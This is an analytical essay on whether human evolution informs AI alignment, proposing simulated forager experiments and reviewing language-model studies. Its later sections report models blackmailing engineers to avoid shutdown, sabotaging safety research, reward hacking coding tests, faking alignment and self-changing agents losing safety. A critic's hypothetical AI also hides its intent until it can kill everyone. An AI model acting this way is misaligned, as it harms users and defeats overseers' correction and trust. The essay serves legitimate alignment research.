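where h² is heritability, f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average family size that children experience. θ is larger than f because large families contain more children. For example, if one woman has one child and another has three, f is 2, but the four children live in families with an average of (1 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.5.

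Collins and Page also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for how counts vary, which makes θ equal to f + 1. With their heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, however low it starts. In their model, world fertility at the end of the century is 2.21, compared with 1.82 without the genetic effect.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, point out that by this formula, fertility in rich countries should have been rising for the past half century. It fell. They also show that a group with large families can shrink if too many of its children leave its way of life. If F is the number of daughters per woman in the group, p is the share of daughters who go on to have large families themselves, and nobody joins from outside, then the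 group shrinks when

p × F < 1.

If women in the group average 1.2 daughters and 80% of those daughters keep the pattern of large families, each woman has an average of 0.96 daughters who keep it. In one example, a quarter of the daughters born outside the group also adopt the pattern, and women outside average about a third of a daughter each. Even with these additions, the whole population eventually shrinks by a little over 1% per generation.

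Groups with large families are also having fewer children than they used to. Arenberg and colleagues found falling fertility in all but two of 48 mostly poorer countries, and in each of 16 groups of women in India. A model by economists Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa, described in Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026), is more hopeful, however. In it, religious communities that have many children and keep most of them gain an ever larger share of the population, which makes extinction unlikely. These communities would pass on high fertility mostly through culture, so humanity would survive without any change in people's innate desires.

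Direct measurements show that selection on genes is still happening, though not necessarily on the desire for children. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) studied about 410,000 British people, using scores that add up the effects of many gene variants. Scores that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children, but this pattern was reversed among people who became parents late. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain these results by the earnings people lose when they raise children. Some genes may therefore be spreading because their carriers lose less income by starting a family early.

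The genetic effect may also be smaller than Collins and Page assumed. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate that about 15% of fertility differences are genetic, and argues that widespread birth control reduces the scope for selection. Using that estimate halves the formula's predicted rise, to 0.15 children per generation.

Selection probably favours people who want more children, but no study here has shown that this desire is becoming more common. The habit of having small families passes between friends and neighbours as well as from parents to children. In *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, Vogl describes a race between selection and the spread of this habit, and so far the habit has spread faster than selection could remove it.

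### Including the lineages that died out

Cannell concedes that using human history as evidence is a problem, because people can only observe a history in which their own ancestors survived. They would observe survival with probability 1 whether clever species stop reproducing and die out 1% of the time or 99% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, human survival is therefore no evidence about which rate is right.

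His partial answer is that people could have found the remains of other species that failed, such as the ruined cities of intelligent dinosaurs, but have found none. However, a comment under the essay lists other explanations. Intelligence may be so rare that no earlier species developed it, or the first species to develop it may change the world so much that no second one gets the chance. In either case, there would be no ruins to find, however dangerous intelligence is.

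Repeated simulation solves this problem because the experimenter's existence doesn't depend on how any run turns out. Suppose 100 simulated lineages develop general learning and 90 collapse. Historians in any of the ten surviving lineages would find an unbroken record of success, just as humans do, but the experimenter would see all 100. If none of the 100 collapsed, the experimenter could be 95% confident that the true collapse rate was below about 3%.

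This works only if the experimenter keeps every run. Programmers often discard simulations in which the population dies early, or adjust the world until the agents survive, and either practice brings the bias back. The runs also have to continue well after the population peaks. Otherwise the experimenter would record a lineage like the carriers of gene A in generation 92 as a success.

### A prediction for each version

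Agents in the sweet-food world currently reproduce automatically. To test the fourth reading, they need to be able to choose whether to use 20 units of nutrition to produce an offspring or to make longer trips in search of sweets. They should also be able to refine nutritious food into sweets, since the fourth reading is about what a clever species does to itself.

**Cannell's version predicts that lineages that gain general learning rarely collapse.** To test this, the experimenter could alter the food supply and count a lineage as collapsed if its population falls below 1% of its earlier size within 500 generations. Lineages with fixed behaviour should face the same change, because some populations die out whenever their world changes. If 20% of those collapsed and only 5% of the learners did, general learning would have protected the lineages that gained it. If 20% of the learners collapsed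 and only 5% of the others did, the result would count against Cannell's version, even though 80% of the learners survived.

**Inherited reward weights persist after the shift and still guide behaviour.** This is Sotala's version. If the outer loop stops, the weights persist trivially, because every newborn gets an exact copy of the old reward function. The experimenter therefore has to test whether newborns in the new world still learn to want what the weights reward.

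Sotala's account of family size gives a sharper test. In the old world, an offspring could require 20 units in some regions and 40 in others, so that selection favours agents that have fewer offspring where each one requires more. Newborns then grow up in a new world full of refined sweets, where each offspring requires 40 units. The old rule still works if they have about as many offspring as agents in the 40-unit regions used to, but it has failed if they have almost none, even though its weights haven't changed.

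**Losses shrink if selection continues.** Grace's version implies this, since whatever fails to persist makes room for something that does, and Cannell also expects it. In the original new world, where offspring arrive automatically, sweet-seekers have 1.5 offspring each, while equally skilled agents that eat whatever is nearest have 7.5. If one agent in a million is born without a preference for sweets and passes this trait on, its descendants will be the majority after nine generations. If the trait gave an advantage of only 5%, this would take about 280 generations. Correction may also come too late. If sweet-seekers have 0.75 offspring each, a population of 10,000 falls to one after 32 generations, and a variant with 5% more offspring would still be dying out.

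The two genes show when continued selection should make things worse. In one well-mixed population, a habit that helps the agent but ruins everyone's food supply will spread like gene A, and losses will grow each generation. To test Cannell's reply that selection between groups can stop such a habit, the simulation could split the same agents into many isolated populations and let survivors resettle places where others have died out. If losses still kept growing, continued selection would be no reason to expect recovery from shared harms.

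## Where the predictions coincide and what separates them

Suppose an experimenter moves evolved foragers to the new sweet-food world and gets four results. The foragers keep seeking sweet food. The more capable ones have lower goal retention. The foragers' scores don't help forecast how agents trained by gradient descent will behave. The foragers' population grows by half every generation. Each result supports a different reading of the four, and none contradicts another.

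This can happen because the readings answer different questions:

| Reading | Question | What the experimenter measures |
|---|---|---|
| First | What goal does an agent acquire? | its choice between sweet, empty food and bland, nutritious food |
| Second | How do its goal and its competence change when the world changes? | both, plotted against the size of the change |
| Third | Do results from two-loop training carry over to one-loop training? | whether evolved agents' scores improve forecasts about directly trained ones |
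| Fourth | How large is the loss, and by what measure? | population, inherited desires or survival |

According to the strong version of the first reading, agents do not acquire the outer objective as a goal. This still conflicts with Cannell's view that creatures generally do want to reproduce, as far as their abilities allow. Cannell gives the example of an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of their children and kin. The third and fourth readings are also still hard to combine.

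In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares distinguishes two claims. The first is that people trade fitness off against other things. The second, more controversial claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. Someone could accept everything Soares says about people and still reject the second claim, because it also depends on how much loss is tolerable.

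A commenter under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and distinguishes four claims about an algorithm that trains a model on a reward X:

1. The model will not necessarily want X.
2. The model cannot possibly want X.
3. Without special precautions, the model will probably fail catastrophically to achieve X.
4. If the model wants something that correlates with X, it will end up doing a lot of X.

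The commenter expected everyone to accept claim 1 and almost nobody to accept claim 2. Cannell mostly agreed, but denied that evolution is an example of claim 1. The commenter guessed that Soares would give claim 3 a probability of 90% or more. They gave it about 50% themselves for the kind of algorithm they expect developers to use, but refused to give a number for learning algorithms in general. They thought claim 4 also depends on the case, because a correlation that holds in familiar situations can break once an AI can reshape the world.

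### The predictions side by side

This table collects the predictions for the sweet-food world:

| Condition | First reading | Second reading | Third reading | Fourth reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-loop agents in the new world, with the outer loop stopped | they seek sweets, and goal retention follows the share of sweets that are nutritious | competence holds up better than goal retention | a large mismatch | few lineages collapse (Cannell); inherited weights still guide behaviour (Sotala) |
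| One-loop agents, frozen | they pursue proxies too | the same gap opens | a much smaller mismatch | goals hold up fairly well |
| Two-loop agents, frozen or raised afresh | both seek sweets, even if newborns can sense births (strong version) | no prediction | the two can differ widely | newborns still learn to want what the weights reward (Sotala) |
| The outer loop continues | the sweet tooth fades slowly | correction comes too late if agents change their world faster | no prediction | losses shrink, except for shared harms |
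| Agents can sense births | evolved rewards still favour sweetness (weak version) and nearly ignore births (strong version) | no prediction | newborns switch to bland food only if births carry enough weight | births get a large weight (Cannell) |
| Ability rises | a sweet-seeker's goal retention stays the same | goal retention falls | no prediction | learners collapse less often than lineages with fixed behaviour (Cannell) |
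| Evolved and directly trained agents in many paired worlds | evolved scores improve the forecast | evolved scores improve the forecast | evolved scores add nothing | evolved scores improve the forecast, if human history is to say anything about AI |

Most people would run the experiment in the top row first, but it is the least useful for telling the readings apart, because a single set of results can match every prediction in that row.

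### Results that fit several readings

If evolved foragers keep eating sweets that no longer feed them, supporters of the first reading will count this as a successful prediction. But Pope expects the same result, and calls the gap between human values and fitness "an easily predicted consequence" of having two loops.

In a comment under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope explains how the same fact about learning can be harmless in AI but lead to trouble in evolution. His example is the hypothesis that agents trained by reinforcement learning simply do what they're trained to do, which he considers false, but closer to the truth than most readers of the forum think. This would be good news for AI, but in evolution it implies that ancestral and modern humans, as separate training runs, will behave very differently.

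A forager that learns perfectly will learn to eat bland food in the new environment if it is rewarded for births, but will eat sweets until it dies if it is rewarded only for sweetness. Seeing evolved foragers eat sweets therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong with how they learn, and gradient descent on the right reward might still work well.

Sotala and supporters of the first reading can describe the same run in opposite terms. These figures all come from the skilled sweet-seekers in the new world:

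| Quantity | Result | Who would cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on sweetness in the reward function | unchanged | Sotala, as a success |
| Sweet items gathered | 300, up from 100 | supporters of the second reading, as competence |
| Goal retention | 0.10, down from 0.95 | supporters of the first and second readings, as a failure |
| Offspring per forager | 1.5 | Cannell, as a success |
| Offspring of an equally skilled nutrition-seeker | 15 | Cannell's critics, as the missed opportunity |

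Responding to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, a critic illustrated the disagreement by imagining an AI that wants to make tiny metal squiggles. It keeps people happy while they can switch it off, then kills everyone and makes squiggles once they can't. Sotala finds it encouraging when drives persist, but the critic's AI is dangerous because its drive stayed the same all along.

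The same run can also fit both Cannell's reading and his critics'. Suppose a million sweet-seekers live alongside 1,000 foragers that eat whatever is nearest, and selection continues. If each sweet-seeker has 1.5 offspring and each forager has 7.5, there are about 5.1 million sweet-seekers and 3.2 million foragers after four generations. This is a success by Cannell's measure, because the total population has grown eightfold, but a failure by his critics' measure, because the sweet-seekers' share has fallen from 99.9% to 62%.

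Byrnes notes, crediting Sotala, that a species' average relative fitness is fixed by definition, so "falling relative fitness" can't describe humans as a whole. It can describe some people becoming less fit relative to others, or a person doing worse than they could have done.

The commenter who listed the four claims suspected that much of the dispute with Cannell was about emphasis. By evolution's standard, things could be far worse, as Cannell stresses, for example if nobody cared about their children. They could also be far better, as the commenter stresses, for example if men paid their life savings to become sperm donors.

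Good results can be ambiguous too. If a frozen one-loop agent switches to bland food in the new world, that fits both the third reading, on which direct training avoids the human problem, and the fourth, on which there wasn't much of a problem in the first place.

### Conditions that divide the readings

**One-loop controls** distinguish the first reading from the third only if the evolved and directly trained agents differ in nothing but the number of loops. It is easy to change something else by accident.

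*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an environment that copies AI agents if they take the rewarded action and eliminates them otherwise. In 80% of generations, the environment rewards every copy that completes its task. In the other 20%, it instead rewards every copy that follows a rule of conduct. A copy that always does the task succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. In the lineage that grows fastest in the long run, 80% of copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, so each copy succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

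Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks by gradient descent in a version with 144 situations. One network learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and another learned to repeat its own rewarded actions. Both got the same information and could go back over their whole history. After 20,000 generations, the predicting network's choices gave a long-run growth rate within about 0.1% of the best possible per generation. The other network's choices gave about a third of the best rate and were still getting worse, because the network was moving towards always taking the action that pays off more often.

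If a bad season hits all foragers at once, agents selected for the growth of their lineage may hedge against it while agents trained on their own births do not. This difference would look like an effect of having two loops, but the choice of score would have caused it. The experimenter should therefore score both sets of agents the same way.

Comparing frozen agents with freshly raised ones separates the strong version of the first reading from the third, Pope's. The strong version predicts that both kinds go for sweets, while on Pope's account a freshly raised agent may learn something quite different.

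A third group, old agents that keep learning after the move, is harder to interpret because the result depends on when the experimenter looks. In one of Brennan and colleagues' calculations, an agent has 100 experiences in which only conduct is rewarded, followed by a period in which only the task is rewarded. The agent needs 100 of the new experiences to become as likely to choose the task as the rule, but it will more likely than not break the rule at least once within the first 12. Likewise, an experimenter who recorded an old forager's first bland meal would report a much faster change than one who waited for its usual diet to shift.

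**Letting selection continue** would separate Grace's version of the fourth reading from the second reading. Grace's version implies that losses shrink as better-adapted foragers spread. On the second reading, capable agents can transform their world again before selection has adapted them to the last change. The experimenter can let the foragers refine food into sweets and vary how quickly they can do so. Losses that shrink at every speed would favour Grace's version, while losses that shrink only when refining is slow would favour the second reading.

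A recovery would leave open what the agents want. *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks readers to imagine that human technology stays at its current level while selection on humans continues for vastly longer. Three kinds of people might come to dominate:

- people who value genetic fitness itself;
- people who value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible;
- people with other long-term goals, who pursue fitness to gain power for those goals.

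All of them would score well on goal retention for as long as selection lasted. Telling them apart would require changing the situation again. People who simply want many children should accept a treatment that replaces their children's DNA, while people who want to spread their genes should refuse it. People who pursue fitness for the sake of power should lose interest once they learn that selection has ended. *Scheming AIs* suggests asking which kind would require the smallest change to people's current values, or the change that selection could make most easily. That makes wanting many children, which is a proxy, look like a serious candidate.

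**Making fitness available as a signal** separates the strong version of the first reading from Cannell's view that creatures want to reproduce as far as they can. If foragers can sense births, the strong version predicts that evolved reward functions will give births almost no weight.

A low weight on births might only mean that the learner can't learn much from such a rare signal. The experimenter can check this by directly giving some newborns a reward aligned with evolution. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* calls a reward aligned in this sense if maximizing it also maximizes the agent's fitness. Such a reward may not be the best one for a real learner, which may fail to maximize it. If these newborns leave fewer offspring than the evolved agents do, a proxy works better for this learner, which would explain why the outer loop selected one. If they leave as many, difficulty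 of learning no longer explains why evolved rewards give births little weight, and the strong version becomes more plausible.

Testing foragers at **several levels of ability** separates the first reading from the second, provided that the experimenter also controls whether the foragers change the world themselves. Byrnes observes that ice cream, video games and social media all satisfy innate drives more directly than what came before, so people seem to push their surroundings towards whatever their brains reward. Foragers that refine their own food would do the same, and more capable ones would do it more. If the experimenter makes the change instead, it can be the same for every level of ability. If goal retention falls with ability only when the foragers make the change themselves, then ability affects what they do to the food, but not necessarily their goals.

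Using four or five grades also shows whether the fall is gradual or sudden. This matters because Soares expects trouble only past some threshold, and a comparison between just two kinds of agent could easily miss a threshold.

Only a measure of success chosen in advance can separate Cannell's reading from his critics', since they accept the same observations. Many cases in biology count as success by one measure and failure by another. Sotala describes bushes that evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The trees take over, so they succeed by relative frequency. But once every plant is a tree, they shade each other and bear less fruit than the bushes did, so the average number of offspring has fallen.

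In a simulation, the experimenter writes the outer objective into the program but still has to choose how to average the results. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* starts from the fact that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, and that humans are a small part of all life by some counts. The choice of weighting also matters for simulated lineages. Suppose nine lineages shrink to 1,000 foragers each with a goal retention of 0.10, and a tenth grows to a million with 0.90. Average goal retention is 0.18 if each lineage counts equally and 0.89 if each forager does.

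A standard can also be too loose to rule anything out. A commenter under *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* points out that if natural selection favours whatever continues to exist, almost any process might count as aligned with it, since everything ends in a burnt-out universe that lasts a very long time.

### How far a result should move opinion

Take two views about AI training. On one, results from two-loop training carry over to one-loop training. On the other, which is the third reading, they don't. Someone who starts at 50% for each might assign these invented probabilities:

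| Result | Probability if results carry over | Probability if they don't | Chance that results carry over, after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved foragers seek sweets in the new world | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| In paired worlds, evolved agents' scores improve forecasts about directly trained ones | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% |
| In paired worlds, they don't | 0.3 | 0.8 | 27% |

The 78% comes from 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2). A second success in an independent set of paired worlds would raise it to about 92%. Repeating the experiment in the top row a hundred times would still leave the reader at 50%.

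Pope compares the human burst in abilities to the top row of this table. Pope adds that most pairs of observations have no useful bearing on each other. For example, nobody studies the dust on a pillow to learn about North Korea's nuclear weapons. Evolution and AI development share some causes, but Pope thinks these play such different roles in each that studying them in evolution leads only to trivial conclusions about AI.

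A critic could say that 0.2 is too low, because two sets of agents in the same worlds are bound to have something in common, and that evolved scores would improve the forecast half the time even if the third reading were right. With 0.5 in place of 0.2, the same success would raise the chance only to 58%. After seeing the result, people who hold the third reading would have a motive to choose the higher figure and their opponents the lower one, so both sides need to agree on the figure before the run.

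### Designs that build in their answer

An experimenter can accidentally guarantee a result. If the possible reward functions include nothing about births, evolved foragers will have to pursue proxies, and the first reading will seem to succeed. If the experimenter picks a change that makes sweets worthless, any agent that still likes sweets will have low goal retention.

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates populations of AI models, each of which holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Models reproduce according to their test scores, and Eicher sets the correlation ρ between score and value. In the simplest version, as ρ rose from 0 to 1, the final average true value rose from about −0.03 to 0.40. The share of deceptive beliefs, which score well but have negative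 value, fell from 35% to zero.

Both ends of that range follow from the set-up. At ρ = 0, a good score carries no information about value, so selecting for it can't raise value. At ρ = 1, every belief that scores above zero also has a value above zero, so there are no deceptive beliefs to select. Even before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π,

which is 25% at ρ = 0, about 10% at ρ = 0.8 and zero at ρ = 1. Eicher calls the finding that better tests lead to less deception "relatively trivial".

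Other results from the same simulation were less predictable. Selecting much harder for good scores mostly made the population settle faster and barely changed the final values. In a version with three clusters of beliefs, only 10% of the initial beliefs came from the cluster that Eicher labelled deceptive, yet deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. The rise may be smaller than it looks, because the 32% includes every belief with a good score and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from, and some beliefs in the other clusters may have fit that description from the start.

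The sweet-food world has the same weakness as Eicher's simplest version, because an experimenter who makes 10% of the sweet items nutritious has already decided what any sweet-seeker will score. The experimenter can discover only whether the agents are still sweet-seekers. To make the outcome less predetermined, the program could give nutritious food several marks in the old world, such as sweetness, a red skin and nearness to water, and choose at random how each mark later changes. Nobody would then know in advance which mark the agents would follow or how much following it would lower their scores.

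The answer can also depend on how the experimenter plots the results. Hubinger and colleagues describe a method from earlier research that plots a learned reward and the true one for the same stretches of behaviour, and counts the learned reward as aligned if the two rise together. Suppose the experimenter does this for sweet-seekers of different skill in the new world. Those that gather 100 sweets have 0.5 offspring and those that gather 300 have 1.5, so reward and fitness rise together and the sweet tooth looks aligned. If every agent instead gathers 300 items and they differ only in how many are sweet, each extra sweet lowers nutrition by 0.8 units, and the same sweet tooth looks harmful. Only the second plot tests the goal, because the first also reflects differences in skill.

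Preregistration means publishing the design and the planned analysis before running the experiment. For the sweet-food world it would need to specify:

- the set of possible reward functions, including one that rewards births;
- the range from which the program draws the changes, and the number of worlds;
- how long the outer loop runs, and when the measurements take place;
- the yardstick for success, and whether lineages or individual agents count equally in the averages;
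- the test that shows whether agents understand what fitness is;
- the facts that a forecaster may use in the paired worlds;
- what happens to runs in which the population dies out early;
- the probability that supporters of each reading assign to each possible result.

Supporters may not want to provide the last item, and they should be free to leave it blank where their reading makes no prediction. A blank would still be useful, because nobody could later present the result as support for that reading.

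The experimenter will also need trial runs to find settings in which foragers survive at all. The experimenter should publish those runs but exclude them from the analysis, because their results will guide the choice of final settings.

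## The same predictions tested on language models

The human case is supposed to inform expectations about trained AI systems, and a few experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested such systems directly, using language models. Developers use gradient descent first to train a network to predict huge amounts of human-written text, which they call pretraining, and then to turn it into an assistant using examples and rewards. None of the experiments compares a language model with agents that have evolved rewards, so they can't settle whether evolution is informative about gradient descent. But they measure how well goals persist when a directly trained system encounters something new.

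### Good behaviour in unfamiliar dilemmas

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this. Their main test averages three dilemmas, in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word:

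| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in dilemmas much like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, but the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of an AI turning down nearly the same temptation made little difference. Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test, even though the AI in the advice conversations faced no temptation. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when Claude did not first rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why.

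Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best in them. Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such dilemmas. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training.

The first reading explains the failure well. In dilemmas built like the test, an agent that has learned to refuse a certain kind of bait behaves just like one with good values, so training can't distinguish them. The audits could distinguish them because they included other kinds of situations.

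Whether the results favour the second reading depends on why Claude misbehaved. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: that safety training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, that bad behaviour learned in other training had carried over, or that safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had taken place in ordinary chat, without tools. In an unfamiliar role, the model relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, probably including a lot of science fiction. It sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

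So the model could carry out a blackmail plan in a setting where its restraint failed, which looks like the second reading's pattern. But developers had been training abilities in more and more settings while safety training stayed narrow. The agents in CoinRun likewise practised on varied obstacles but always found the coin in the same place. This uneven training could produce the gap between ability and restraint even if goals are no harder to generalize than skills. Consistent with this, the model improved faster on the dilemmas when Kutasov and colleagues added tools to some of the chat exercises, even though the tools were useless for the task.

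The study reports rates of misbehaviour but no matching measure of competence, so it can't provide the two curves that the second reading needs. A model that had only become timid would score as well as one with good values. A supporter of the fourth reading could also point out that Claude resisted temptation in 78% of runs before the extra training.

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), was less encouraging, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

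The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and found some that carried over, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Lindsey offers an informed judgement but no rate, so the remark supports the second reading only loosely. If alignment training sometimes carries over a long way but often doesn't, it would be useful to know which training will, and the second reading doesn't predict that.

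### When cheating pays

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reinforcement learning with a faulty reward. They trained models on coding tasks with loopholes that let a model pass the tests without solving the problem. Exploiting such a loophole is called reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. These models still cheated, but their misbehaviour did not spread beyond cheating.

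Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. They took 103 programming problems and changed the tests to require wrong answers, so an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at two ways to cheat. A program could quit before the tests ran, or recognize each test and return the answer needed to pass.

A single misbehaviour score combined ten measures, including a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Among models that had permission to cheat, it stayed close to the level of models that hadn't cheated.

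The remedy may not work everywhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a reproduction at the UK AI Security Institute. According to Jose and Stastny, giving permission had no measurable benefit in that reproduction.

The reward function rewarded cheating, so cheating is not a proxy in the first reading's sense. A cheating model's goal retention is near 1 if the outer objective is to pass the tests, but close to zero if the objective is to solve the problems, which is what a developer would want. The sweet-food world avoids this ambiguity because the program counts actual offspring.

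The sabotage is harder to explain on the first reading, since the coding tasks never rewarded it. Jose and Stastny think pretraining had already linked cheating with bad behaviour in general, so rewarding cheating encouraged other bad behaviour too. Permission to cheat would break the link by giving the model an innocent reason for cheating.

This result is good evidence for an assumption behind the first two readings, that behaviour in training doesn't determine what an agent will pursue elsewhere. Models with and without permission to cheat learned to do so for the same reward, then behaved very differently. But it does little to distinguish between the two readings, because the first would have predicted the wrong new behaviour and the second doesn't predict a particular one. The result is also evidence against the idea that direct training alone keeps goals intact, though Pope's argument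 was only about what we can learn from evolution.

### Telling a model what to want

On the strong version of the first reading, agents don't come to want the outer objective just because they learn what it is. Kutasov and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The material wasn't aimed at the blackmail dilemma, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

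This result may not count against the strong version as much as it appears to, because the training did more than tell the models what Anthropic wanted. Some documents described Claude as already having the right values, and the stories portrayed admirable characters and their reasons for acting, so the models also had someone to imitate. A forager that receives a reliable sign of nutritional value has no such example to imitate.

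The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, a sign that they had not fully taken on the values they had learned about. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. It resembles Hubinger and colleagues' distinction between modelling an objective and internalizing it.

Jose and Stastny got a more discouraging result from a similar method. Before their model learned to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view, defending it in debates and rating its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

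Once it had learned to cheat, though, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the others. Teaching the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable did not work, although telling it so in its instructions had.

Documents could steer the model in another case. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents saying that models which cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often. The original model did not strongly associate cheating with this style of ethics, so the documents only had to create the association. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents work less well when they have to override an association from pretraining. They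 tested only one model, and their documents contained very little text compared with its pretraining data.

Their result matters for the planned test of whether foragers understand fitness. A model can describe a belief, apply it and defend it under pressure, but later rewards can still change its behaviour as if the belief weren't there. Supporters of the strong version could fairly cite this, although the belief was about cheating, not the model's own goal. The two studies used different models, documents and measures, so it's unclear which difference explains why one worked much better.

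### Agents that change themselves

Byrnes's account of the second reading depends on a change that humans brought about themselves. Some language-model agents now also change after training, by keeping notes, rewriting their own instructions or building tools, all of which can leave their weights unchanged.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent that summarized strategies from its past work. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after it had worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and was shown its strategies. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the agent neither refused nor fulfilled the request.

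In another experiment, agents received records of earlier jobs and how people had reacted. A customer service agent might see that refunds led to good ratings and begin offering them to people who hadn't asked for one. A medical agent, whose soothing advice patients had liked before, told a patient with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had worked earlier, against the interests of the user or the business.

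The refunds fit the first reading almost perfectly, because they went together with good ratings and the agent kept offering them where they served no purpose. But Shao and colleagues wrote the histories for these 40 cases by hand, so they also chose the proxy. The 60% is therefore little evidence of how often agents would pick up such habits in normal use, though they saw similar behaviour when they simulated the earlier conversations as well.

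Agents can also change by training their own weights. When Shao and colleagues had models invent coding problems and learn from solving them, the models' safety scores declined gradually over 200 training steps. The exercise didn't reward harmful behaviour, but it included no safeguard to preserve the earlier safety training.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could change themselves with otherwise identical agents that couldn't. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to email, calendars, and financial and health records. Each self-changing agent could update one thing, either its instructions, its memory or its tools. The experimenters then switched off updates and gave both kinds of agent new tasks, all of which the agents could complete safely.

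Averaged over three language models, the changing agents completed 47.2% of the new tasks and the fixed ones 35.7%. The changing agents also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the fixed ones failed none. The safety results shouldn't be taken at face value, because Das and colleagues' program took tests that the fixed agent passed and rewrote them to find versions that only the changing agent would fail.

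Counting every version the program tried gives a fairer comparison. The changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%), and the fixed agents failed 833 times (24%). Even this may overstate the difference, because all the versions came from a search for failures.

The second reading predicts greater competence and worse behaviour, and this experiment measured both. But the agents got feedback only on whether they had completed a task, and never saw their safety scores. One agent, for example, built a tool that hid private details only if the tool's user chose that option. If developers give feedback on one thing and not another, the second can easily get worse, whatever is true of goals and capabilities in general. A fairer test would give the agents equally good feedback on competence and behaviour.

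Self-changing agents also complicate the third reading. They keep learning after gradient descent has stopped, and in Das and colleagues' experiment, the feedback they learned from left out part of what people wanted. This is closer to Pope's description of humans than ordinary training is. But it is still far from a brain that learns for decades, and these agents mostly changed their own notes and tools, whereas humans changed the world around them.

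### How language models differ from foragers

The sweet-food foragers start with random behaviour and learn only from what happens to them, whereas a language model starts its training as an assistant with associations from an enormous amount of human writing. This weakens the first reading's prediction of which goals will emerge. For the foragers, an experimenter can list everything that correlated with nutrition and expect the agents to pursue something on the list. For a language model, the experimenter also has to know what else the model associates with the rewarded behaviour. For example, a model rewarded for cheating also turned to sabotage.

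The same inheritance can also help developers. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour by training on just 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow the constitution. Foragers trained by gradient descent have no existing concept of good character for the training to build on, so a simulation could also make direct training look worse than it is.

Language models can also represent the intended goal before anyone rewards them for pursuing it, which human ancestors couldn't do with inclusive fitness. This difference weakens the inference from humans to AI, especially in the strong version of the first reading. Simulation results transfer better to language models if the simulated agents can sense births from the start than if fitness is hidden from them.

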